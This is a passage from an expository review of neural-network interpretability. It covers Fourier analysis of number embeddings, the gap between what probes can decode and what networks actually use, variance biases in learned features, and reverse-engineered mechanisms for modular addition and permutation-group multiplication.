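A sets the distance between classes, and B sets the spread within them. The table shows the results for the numbers 0 to 24 with T = 5 and A = 1.

| | B = 0.1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 |
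| Embeddings of 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1, 11, 21, 31, 41 |
| Between-class variance | 2 | 2 |
| Within-class variance | 0.02 | 200 |
| Power Φ₅ | 50 | 50 |
| Best linear accuracy | 100% | 36% |

With B = 10, the remainders along the line are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1, 2 and so on. A linear classifier can only cut the line into five intervals, one for each class. It gets one number right in each of the five blocks and at most one more at each of its four cuts, so it classifies at most 9 of the 25 numbers correctly. For 1,000 numbers and period 10, the same reasoning gives a maximum accuracy of 10.9%.

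This construction preserves the power at period 5 but may not preserve a peak there. When B is 10, the steady rise from block to block puts power of about 108 and 53 at the two neighbouring frequencies. The power at period 5 is 18, so a plot would show a dip there.

The conclusion still holds if the variation is random instead of a steady rise. For example, with 1,000 numbers, a period of 10 and A = 1, we can add independent noise with ten times the between-class variance. The power at period 10 is then more than 30 times the background power, but the best linear classifier gets only about 14% of last digits right. The Fourier sum averages over the hundred numbers in each class, which cancels most of the noise, whereas a probe has to classify each number separately.

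### Where the LSTM's signal lies

Real embeddings have many dimensions, and a probe can choose the direction in which it looks. What counts is the largest value of

(vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v)

over all directions v, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance along v. Suppose a periodic signal has variance 1, and the within-class variance is 100 along one unit and 0.01 along another. If the signal lies along the first unit, the ratio is 0.01. If it lies along the second, the ratio is 100. The power is the same in both cases, because it is summed over units.

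Fu and colleagues show that the best ratio must lie between Φ_T / (N(T − 1)λ_max) and Φ_T / (Nλ_min), where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S_W. For period 10 in the LSTM, λ_max was 8,569 times λ_min, so these limits barely constrain the ratio. The LSTM's measured ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

They attribute the LSTM's failure to this unevenness. Uneven scatter makes the failure possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the scatter in the two-unit example is equally uneven whether or not the signal is readable. The signal must also lie mainly along the noisy directions, and the measured ratio is the evidence that it does.

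Recurrence does not explain the LSTM's result, because Gated DeltaNet is also recurrent. Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. The Fourier peaks were present with and without residual connections, but adding the connections reduced the unevenness to 1,048 and raised κ to 85% for period 2 and 39% for period 10.

Fu and colleagues describe the successful models as having "linearly separable" classes, but the LSTM's classes are probably linearly separable too, in the literal sense. The embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, and a linear classifier can split 1,000 points in that many dimensions in any way, unless the points lie in a smaller subspace. The difference is that the LSTM's embeddings lack a regularity that a probe can learn from some numbers and apply to others.

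### Changing the training text

Fu and colleagues also trained the transformer on altered versions of the text, or restricted which tokens it could use together. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared every time, but the probes' success varied.

| Training condition | κ, period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53% |
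| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 52% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 41% |
| Numbers swapped with a run of numbers from other documents | 29% |
| Every number resampled at random | Chance |

The last condition is the most informative. It replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies, so "a 30-day month" might become "a 412-day month". A model trained on this text can learn only how common each number is, not how 412 relates to 402 or to any particular words. Frequency alone was enough to produce nearly the same Fourier spectrum.

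A likely reason is that these models use the same vectors to read tokens and to score candidates for the next token. Training gives common numbers vectors that yield higher scores, so the periodic pattern in how often numbers occur carries over to their embeddings. Unlike the month circle, these peaks do not depend on word co-occurrence.

The other conditions show that several sources make the remainders readable. Swapping numbers between documents, which keeps realistic runs of numbers but separates them from their surrounding words, reduced κ by about two thirds. Hiding all other numbers, which keeps the surrounding words, reduced κ by about half. The optimiser also mattered. The transformer reached 85% with Muon and 72% with AdamW, although the spectra were nearly the same.

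Training on addition alone led to the same result by a different route. In sums of up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each number into groups of three digits, and the model has to produce each group of the answer by adding two groups and dropping any multiple of 1,000. The resulting embeddings had clear peaks and nearly perfect κ for periods 2, 5 and 10. When every operand and answer fitted into one token, the model never had to drop a multiple of 1,000, and κ stayed near chance. One of these models still learned to add pairs it had not seen, so it apparently did not need embeddings from which a probe could decode the remainder.

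The number base also mattered. Addition in base 15 produced readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15, but addition in base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can break the task into smaller cyclic ones in bases 10 and 15, which split into coprime factors (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), but not in base 16. This can't be the whole explanation, because their argument about wrap-around sums should also favour periods 2, 4 and 8 in base 16.

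### A readable property may still be unused

Even the transformer's high κ does not show that later layers use the last digit, because a probe can read information that the network does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image that contained objects, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

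*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The probe's direction alone was not enough to identify which of its features also mattered to the model's behaviour.

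For numbers, Fu and colleagues offer indirect evidence of use. They fine-tuned two of their transformers on six- and nine-digit addition, and the one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on text with randomly resampled numbers. But the second model had never seen numbers used sensibly, so it probably lacked much besides readable remainders. Feucht and colleagues offer more direct evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, Fourier features of a sum become readable around layer 15, and their interventions indicate that both operands reach the final token around the same layer.

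### Two features learned equally well

Analyses of a network's representations can find properties the network doesn't use and overlook ones it uses constantly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* demonstrates this in networks whose correct computation is known in advance. Each network receives a list of zeros and ones and gives two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer copies one input, and the hard answer is whether an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The network has to ignore the remaining inputs, which are random.

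After training, a network with four hidden layers answered both questions perfectly on new inputs. Each answer is a linear readout of the last hidden layer, so the two features play the same role from that point on. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of that layer's variance each feature explained. For a feature with two values, this is the between-class variance divided by the total variance, and Fourier power measures the same between-class variance for remainders. They reported over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

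To check that the network used both features, the researchers computed the difference between the layer's predicted activity with a feature present and with it absent, and added multiples of that difference to the activations. This could flip every easy answer without changing any hard one. It could also flip the hard answers without changing the easy ones, unless the multiple was extremely large.

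Changing the hard answers took a smaller push because the hard feature's two class means are closer together. The variance a balanced feature explains is the square of half the distance between its class means, so a tenfold difference in variance is only a 3.2-fold difference in distance. A readout can make up for the smaller distance with larger weights, provided that activity varies little along the hard feature's direction for other reasons. The hard feature has a good ratio of between-class to within-class variance even though its between-class variance is small, unlike the LSTM, whose ratio is poor despite its strong periodic power.

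### Why the easy feature dominates

The order of learning causes part of this gap in variance. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the feature could be read from the network with at least 98% accuracy even before training. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. In joint training, the easy feature's share of variance kept growing long after its accuracy had reached 100%, mostly while the network was improving on the hard feature, so variance does not simply track what a network is currently learning.

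A second cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, a network could compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, using a hidden layer with one unit that detects the input (1, 0) and another that detects (0, 1). The output adds the two. Both units serve only to compute XOR, yet if the four inputs are equally common, the value of XOR explains one third of the layer's variance. The rest is the difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the output discards.

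To allow for this, the researchers measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four inputs behind the hard feature, which covers every function of those inputs. In networks that learned both features together, a large gap remained. In networks that learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished or slightly reversed. They conclude that learning order and the variety of possible codes together account for the imbalance. However, the 16 patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature in the untrained network. Some of the variance they explain after training may therefore reflect input information that was present before training and that the network doesn't use to compute the hard feature.

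The researchers also varied how common a feature was. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The researchers attribute this to fewer effective updates and later learning, but part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. A feature present in a fraction p of the inputs, with its two class means a distance d apart, contributes variance p(1 − p)d². That is 0.25d² for the common feature and 0.09d² for the rare one, so the rare feature would explain about a third as much variance even if the network separated its classes equally well.

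Other influences depend on the architecture. In transformers that report several features one after another, features reported earlier and those with more possible values tended to explain more variance near the output. In image networks without residual connections, colour was the easiest feature to learn and explained the most variance. In ResNets, which have these connections, colour was still the easiest, but shape explained the most variance until the researchers reduced the number of classes and put other objects in the image. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, could even produce a slight bias towards the hard feature when combined with the optimiser Adam. With so many influences, it would be difficult to find a general correction that lets us infer a feature's importance from its variance.

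### Effects on PCA and on comparisons between networks

In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible effect. The plot therefore makes the network's computation look much simpler than it is. If only these two components are kept, the easy answers are still perfect but the hard ones are at chance. The hard answers do not recover until at least four components are kept. Each added easy feature moves the hard one down the ranking by about one component. Deleting the leading components instead damages the easy answers first.

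Sparse autoencoders may also miss features with little variance. Training minimises their squared error, and leaving out a feature with 5% of the variance raises that error much less than leaving out one with 50%.

The same imbalance affects comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis, which is common in neuroscience, computes the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs and correlates the distances in one network with those in another. Suppose a layer contains only an easy and a hard feature, with variances of 50 and 5. Its squared distances would correlate at 0.995 with those of a network that computes only the easy feature, and at 0.10 with those of a network that computes only the hard one. Similarly, real networks trained on both features looked very much like networks trained on the easy one alone, and very unlike those trained on the hard one.

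Two networks can also compute exactly the same function but represent its inputs very differently. The first XOR network represented (1, 0) and (0, 1) differently but gave (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same activations. Another solution has one unit that responds if either input is 1 and one that responds unless both inputs are 1. It gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same activations but represents (0, 0) and (1, 1) differently. The pairwise distances between activations in the two networks have a correlation of about −0.79. In the experiments, networks trained on the same hard features were sometimes less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. Using cosine distance or rank correlation gave similar results.

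Lampinen and colleagues think this complicates comparisons between models and brains. Neuroscientists often treat the similarity between two people's brain activity as the highest score a model could reach. If people compute some features in incompatible ways, a model can reach that score without capturing those features. It is unknown whether brains have the same imbalance, since they learn under different rules and constraints, such as the need to save energy.

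### What representation analysis can still find

Lampinen and colleagues argue that analysing representations can give an incomplete picture, not that it is useless. The easy feature that dominates the plots does control one of the network's answers, and two networks that look similar because of it do share part of their computation. But researchers who study whatever gives the strongest signal may keep finding simple features and miss the complex ones, especially if simple features are also easier to interpret.

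A feature's variance can also affect what a later network learns from the same representations. The researchers trained new classifiers on a network's representations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

Interventions help, but they are not enough by themselves. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on with PCA, regression or clustering, so features that these methods miss go untested. A strong intervention on one feature can also override another that normally contributes to the same behaviour, making the first look like the only cause.

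Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of the behaviour and asking which parts of the activity account for each piece of it. In the two-answer network, this would quickly expose the error, because keeping only the first two components destroys the hard answers. An analyst would know that something was missing without knowing how the network represents it. The check works because the network has only two outputs to test. Nobody can list everything a large language model does, so a low-variance feature that matters only in untested situations would still be missed.

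## Small networks that have been reverse-engineered

When a network learns a single mathematical operation on a small set of inputs, researchers can run every input, read every weight and propose a complete mechanism. They can then ask how much of that mechanism they could have inferred from a spectrum. The most studied operation is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at some modulus, as hours do on a clock face, so 8 + 6 is 2 with modulus 12. Even with modulus 59, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of inputs.

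### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Each number has a learned embedding, and PCA on the embeddings often shows the numbers arranged in a circle. In the plane of two components, the number a sits at

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p,

where p is the modulus and k is a whole number, the circle's frequency. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies, each in its own plane.

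The algorithm called the clock, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and the sine has a similar formula. An attention layer can multiply, since it scales one token's vector by a weight that depends on another token. The network then compares the total angle with that of each candidate answer c. The candidate's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, is

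Q(clock) = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct answer.

The pizza algorithm adds the two vectors instead of the angles:

E(a) + E(b) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The sum points along half the total angle, or in the opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. All pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers cut the disc into slices. To find the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore the sign. It can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting logit is approximately

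Q(pizza) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor causes trouble when two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. With modulus 12 and frequency 1, consecutive numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 0 and 6 are opposite each other and their vectors sum to zero. The same is true of 1 and 7, and of 2 and 8. The correct answers for these pairs are 6, 8 and 10, but the pizza gives every candidate a logit of zero in all three cases. The clock adds the angles instead, so for 0 and 6 it adds 0 and 180 degrees to get 180, which is the angle of 6.

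A circle with twice the frequency can make up for this. At frequency 2, 0 and 6 both sit at 0 degrees, while 3 and 9 both sit at 180, so neither pair cancels. Suppose the network scores each candidate c by the negative of the dot product between the average of the two input vectors and (cos 30°c, sin 30°c). The best candidate is then 6 for the inputs 0 and 6, and 0 for the inputs 3 and 9, both of which are correct. Zhong and colleagues found these accompanying circles in a network that used the pizza algorithm. Its modulus, 59, is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, but a pizza is still more likely to misclassify pairs that are nearly opposite. The accompanying circles had little influence on the trained network's predictions, and alone they gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early in training to make up for the main circles' weakness,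 then lose most of their role as a penalty on large weights prunes the network.

### Telling the clock from the pizza

Both algorithms start from the same circular embeddings, so neither the spectrum of the embeddings nor their Fourier spectrum can distinguish the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues therefore looked at the logits and their gradients. They compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which weights both inputs equally and so cannot multiply them.

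One measure, distance irrelevance, tests whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the average standard deviation of that logit among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. An ideal pizza algorithm scores 0. In an ideal clock algorithm the correct logit never varies, so the ratio is undefined (0/0), and a high value in a real network means only that a − b does not explain the remaining variation. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

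Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. A pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. A clock's gradients point at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 99.37%. The ordinary one scored 33.36%, which is far too low for a pizza but above the zero expected of an ideal clock.

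Zhong and colleagues also isolated one circle at a time by replacing the embeddings with their projection onto two principal components. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula then explained over 99% of the variance in the logits for each of the three main circles, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The 75% is not evidence that the network partly uses the clock algorithm, because the two formulas have a correlation of about 0.90 over all inputs. Even if the logits followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would explain about 80% of their variance.

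The constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with the first six components. Each circle fails on different pairs, and adding their logits corrects many of the errors. The ordinary network reached 100% accuracy with its first six components alone.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Some networks probably combine the two. Networks can also reach perfect accuracy without circular embeddings. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or curves resembling Lissajous figures, and Zhong and colleagues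 left the analysis of their algorithms for later work.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that clocks, pizzas and feed-forward networks without attention all carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation into smaller ones when the modulus has factors with no common divisor other than 1. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

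A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split in this way, so McCracken and colleagues relax the definition. They model each neuron as adding a wave in a to a wave of the same frequency f in b:

N(a, b) = cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n),

where n is the modulus and s and t are shifts. The neuron's output weight for candidate c is a third wave, which peaks at c = s + t. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the waves repeat every six numbers, so the neuron treats numbers with the same remainder modulo 6 exactly alike. With modulus 67 they repeat about every 6.1 numbers, and the neuron treats 0 and 6 almost alike. A set of numbers to which a neuron responds similarly is an approximate coset. Each frequency favours some approximate cosets over others, and the network picks the candidate that does best across all its frequencies.

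McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If a candidate's logit is a sum of m cosine waves with random frequencies, all peaking at the correct answer, then with probability at least ρ the correct logit beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Four frequencies are enough for a 50% chance of a margin of 0.1m when the modulus is 59, six when it is 1,000, and twelve when it is a million. In trained networks of all three types, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

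This account is compatible with both the clock and pizza algorithms. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute the waves very differently. The account predicts how many frequencies a network needs, which the clock and pizza formulas for a single circle do not. But it doesn't predict whether a single circle will fail on opposite inputs, because that depends on whether the network adds vectors or angles. The theorem's logits also lack the pizza's factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so its margins apply more directly to clocks.

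### Discs and tori

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that networks labelled as clocks do not compute as clocks. They analysed clock and pizza networks that Zhong's group had published. They grouped the neurons in the first layer after attention by frequency, then applied PCA to one group's pre-ReLU values for all 3,481 pairs.

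The wave model predicts what PCA should find. Suppose that each neuron applies the same phase φ to both inputs. Its value is then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Every neuron in the group is therefore a weighted sum of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the pizza's vector sum. The data have rank 2, and the points fill a disc. If the phases for a and b are unrelated, the neurons instead combine four uncorrelated quantities of equal variance: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points then lie on a torus, with one circle for each input.

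| Representation | Linear components | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of total angles (ideal clock) | 2 | 1 |
| Disc of vector sums (pizza) | 2 | 2 |
| Torus of separate inputs | 4 | 2 |

In the pizza network, the clock network and a feed-forward network that adds the two embeddings, the first two components explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. In a feed-forward network that receives the embeddings side by side, each of the first four components explained about 25%, as expected for a torus.

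The plot of the two components counts against a clock. An ideal clock would place all 59 pairs with the same answer at one point on a circle, but the clock network's points spread across the disc. The number of components alone does not rule out a clock, since a circle also has two. PCA helped to reject this hypothesis because the clock account specifies exactly which coordinates the layer should contain.

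The rejection of the clock also relied on assumptions about the network. Sorting the neurons by frequency assumes that each neuron has one dominant frequency, and without the sorting PCA would have mixed several discs. To extend the result beyond the plotted networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assume that the wave model holds and that the phases for a and b follow the same distribution. The evidence against the clock is that real neurons fit the wave model well. Their theorem is not separate evidence, because the model contains no term in a + b and so excludes the clock from the start.

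The fit is close but not exact. If a neuron's two phases differ by δ, a fraction sin²(δ/2) of its variance lies outside the disc's two components. A fraction below 1% means δ is typically below about 12 degrees. Across hundreds of trained networks, neurons in both kinds of transformer responded most strongly when a was close to b, as expected if the phases nearly match. Neurons in the side-by-side network did not show this pattern.

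The remaining variance may still matter. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in ordinary-attention networks also have a component that depends on a + b, as expected of a clock. They interpret this as a sign that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. Lampinen's group found networks that relied on a feature accounting for about 5% of a layer's variance, so the network may still use this component despite its small share.

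Gradient symmetricity also still differs between the two kinds of transformer. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, they differed by only 0.02 to 0.03 in phase distribution but by 0.77 in gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues stress that the ranges overlap, so gradient symmetricity cannot classify every network. Still, a difference this large suggests that the networks respond differently to changes in their inputs despite having similar discs. The evidence rules out a pure clock, in which the layer holds only the total angle, but it does not show that the ordinary-attention network is a pure pizza.

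Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) found that the ReLU neurons turn a disc into an answer by approximating an integral. If the shared phase φ is spread evenly around the circle and the output weights are cos(wc + 2φ), adding up all the neurons gives a logit proportional to the pizza formula. If the phases are independent instead, each neuron contributes a factor |cos((w(a − b) + δ)/2)|, where δ is the difference between its phases. Averaging over all values of δ removes the dependence on a − b and leaves a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock formula.

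A torus network should therefore resemble a clock on Zhong's tests even if it has no attention to do the multiplication. The side-by-side network did, with low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance. So neither the formula for the logits nor the circles in the embeddings identify the algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all these networks compute the same map from a torus to a circle, through different intermediate shapes. In networks with up to three layers, they tracked the shapes by counting holes, which distinguishes a circle (one hole) from a disc (none). Discs in the first layer were usually followed by circles in later layers. In all the cases they checked by hand, apparent discs in the logits were circles with holes too small for the method to detect. They also note that adding the torus's coordinates in pairs projects it onto the disc.

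Any network that adds correctly must map pairs of inputs, which form a torus, to answers, which form a circle, so networks share this map because of the task. The intermediate shapes still help explain errors, because a disc merges all pairs of opposite inputs at its centre, while a torus keeps them apart.

### Three accounts of combining permutations

Researchers have had a similar disagreement about networks that combine permutations. Five objects have 120 permutations, which make up the group S₅. The network receives two of them and has to output the permutation that results from applying both, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Unlike in addition, the order affects the result.

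For groups like this one, irreducible representations play the role that frequencies play for signals. Any function of the 120 rearrangements is a sum of parts, each belonging to a different irreducible representation. To find one of these representations, we can write each rearrangement as a 5 × 5 matrix that permutes five coordinates. All these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices that cannot be split any further, known as the standard irreducible representation. A simpler one is the sign, which is 1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

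In trained networks with one hidden layer, each neuron's input weights belong almost entirely to a single irreducible representation, the equivalent of a sharp Fourier peak. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, took this as a sign that the network multiplies matrices. In their account, it looks up the matrices for the two inputs a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that stay in place, minus one. It is 4 for the correct candidate, because abc⁻¹ leaves all five objects in place, and at most 2 for any other.

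This method would solve the task, but in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They found instead that most neurons receive only a few distinct values from each input. These values correspond to cosets, which here are sets such as "all rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5". This set contains 24 of the 120 rearrangements, which divide into five such sets according to where object 1 goes.

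An example adapted from theirs shows how a neuron can use cosets. Suppose the neuron tests whether two rearrangements, carried out one after the other, move object 1 to position 5. The first moves object 1 to some position j, and the second moves whatever is in some position k to position 5, so the combination moves object 1 to position 5 only if j = k. Let the neuron receive 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for k = 1 to 5, and the same values with their signs reversed for j. Its inputs cancel exactly when j = k. Of the other 20 pairs of j and k, 10 give a positive sum and make the neuron fire, and a partner neuron with the signs reversed fires for the remaining 10. If either fires, the output layer favours candidates that do not move object 1 to position 5. There are 25 such tests, one for each object and position, and together they identify any rearrangement.

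To find out how common such neurons are, Stander and colleagues took each neuron and searched the 156 subgroups of S₅ (sets of rearrangements that are closed under combination) for the one whose cosets best explained its values. They did the same for rearrangements of six objects. Across 228 networks, over 99.2% of neurons had less variance within cosets than overall, usually by a factor of more than a million. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅.

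Stander and colleagues regard the neurons' concentration on irreducible representations as a by-product of the cosets, because a function that is constant on cosets can involve only certain representations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, reply that those representations always include the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every group element, and at least one other. Cosets alone therefore cannot explain why each neuron involves just one representation.

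Wu and colleagues propose a third mechanism, the ρ-set circuit, where ρ stands for an irreducible representation. A ρ-set is a set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute among themselves. For the standard representation of S₅, it can consist of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each of the five objects that S₅ permutes. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

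In this case their formula reduces to a simple calculation. Let x and y be the inputs and z a candidate, and define g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. If z is the correct answer, g leaves every object in place. The circuit has five fixed numbers a₁ to a₅, and the candidate's logit is a constant minus

Σ ReLU(aᵢ − a_g(i)),

where g(i) is the position to which g moves object i. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the correct candidate has a penalty of 0. If g swaps the first two objects, the penalty is 2, and if it swaps the first and last, the penalty is 8. As long as the five numbers differ, every wrong candidate has a positive penalty, because the differences add up to zero without all being zero, so at least one is positive.

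The network never computes g explicitly. Each neuron is a coset neuron like the one in the example. The sum depends only on g if all the neurons use the same five numbers, every pair of vectors has the same total weight, and the output weights match the input weights. The earlier accounts left out these conditions on how the neurons fit together. For the input weights of a single neuron, Wu and colleagues prove that their description is equivalent to the two earlier observations combined, namely that the weights belong to one irreducible representation and that they are constant on cosets.

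The ρ-set account also explains why networks learn some representations of S₅ more often than others, which the dimensions of the representations do not. The standard representation and the one formed by multiplying its matrices by the sign are both four-dimensional, but networks learn the standard one much more often. Its smallest ρ-set has five vectors, so its circuit needs 25 neurons, while the other's has ten vectors and its circuit needs 100. Across all the representations of S₅, networks more often learn those whose smallest ρ-set has fewer vectors.

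### Compact proofs

A network with 14,400 possible inputs can be tested on all of them, so researchers can measure its accuracy without knowing its mechanism. Wu and colleagues used exhaustive testing as a baseline for evaluating proposed accounts of the mechanism. If an account correctly describes how the network works, it should allow someone to write a compact proof, which shows that the network is accurate with less work than testing every input.

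Their program takes a network's weights and a description of its mechanism, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. It first builds an idealised network that follows the description exactly, and calculates the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the others. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on every input where the margin exceeds this bound. The guarantee holds even if the description is wrong, because a bad description only produces an idealised network that is far from the real one.

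Because the ρ-set circuit is symmetric, with logits that depend only on g, the margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs. The program can therefore find the margin by running the idealised network once. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ from different random starting points.

| Account used in the proof | Networks | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
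|---|---|---|
| None (testing every input) | All 100 | 100% |
| Cosets | All tested | 0% |
| ρ-sets | All 100 | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets | The 55 with no known deviation | 91.7% |

The average guarantee was 50.4%, but most networks had a guarantee either near 100% or at 0%. The 45 networks with known deviations contributed almost nothing to the average. In some of those 45, the fixed numbers differed between neurons, and in others, some pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral.

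In every network examined, each neuron belonged to a single irreducible representation (the spectral property) and was constant on cosets. All the networks solve the same task perfectly, but the ρ-set account explains only about half of them. An analyst who knew only that the neurons had the spectral property could not have told which ones.

The 91.7% figure is somewhat optimistic, because Wu and colleagues identified the deviations by investigating networks for which the proof had failed. Anyone can check the weights for both deviations without running the proof, so the sorting is not circular. But the sorting would be more convincing if the same two checks predicted which networks in a new set had good guarantees.

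A guarantee of 0% is also weak evidence against an account, as Wu and colleagues warn, so high guarantees are more informative than low ones. The coset account specifies little about the output weights except that they should be lower for one coset than for the rest, and it leaves out the bias that the network adds to each logit. The program has to use the worst case for everything the account leaves open. The guarantees in the coset tests were 0% even though Wu and colleagues had removed the bias from those networks. Turning an informal explanation into a proof also takes judgement, and some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

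### Repeating the coset interventions

Stander and colleagues also tested their account by interfering with the networks. For example, they reversed the sign of the values that neurons receive from one input. By their account, the values from the two inputs should then no longer cancel when the product belongs to the coset, and accuracy fell to zero. Reversing the signs for both inputs preserves the cancellation, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

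To test whether these results were specific to cosets, Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one that contains only 0. It therefore has no useful cosets, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks.

| Intervention | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
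| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Each intervention had an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network. The effects differ in size partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time.

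Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the prediction error on S₅ from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, and in the addition networks from 0.071 to 0.0045. Stander and colleagues had considered the S₅ result especially informative, and the matrix account gave no reason to expect it. Wu and colleagues explain the effect by writing ReLU(u) as (u + |u|)/2. In the ρ-set circuit, the u terms cancel when the neurons are summed, so only |u|/2 affects the logits, and switching to |u| roughly doubles them. If the network already gives the right answers, larger logits make it more confident and reduce the error. The same cancellation occurs in the integral for modular addition, so the result is not evidence for cosets in particular.

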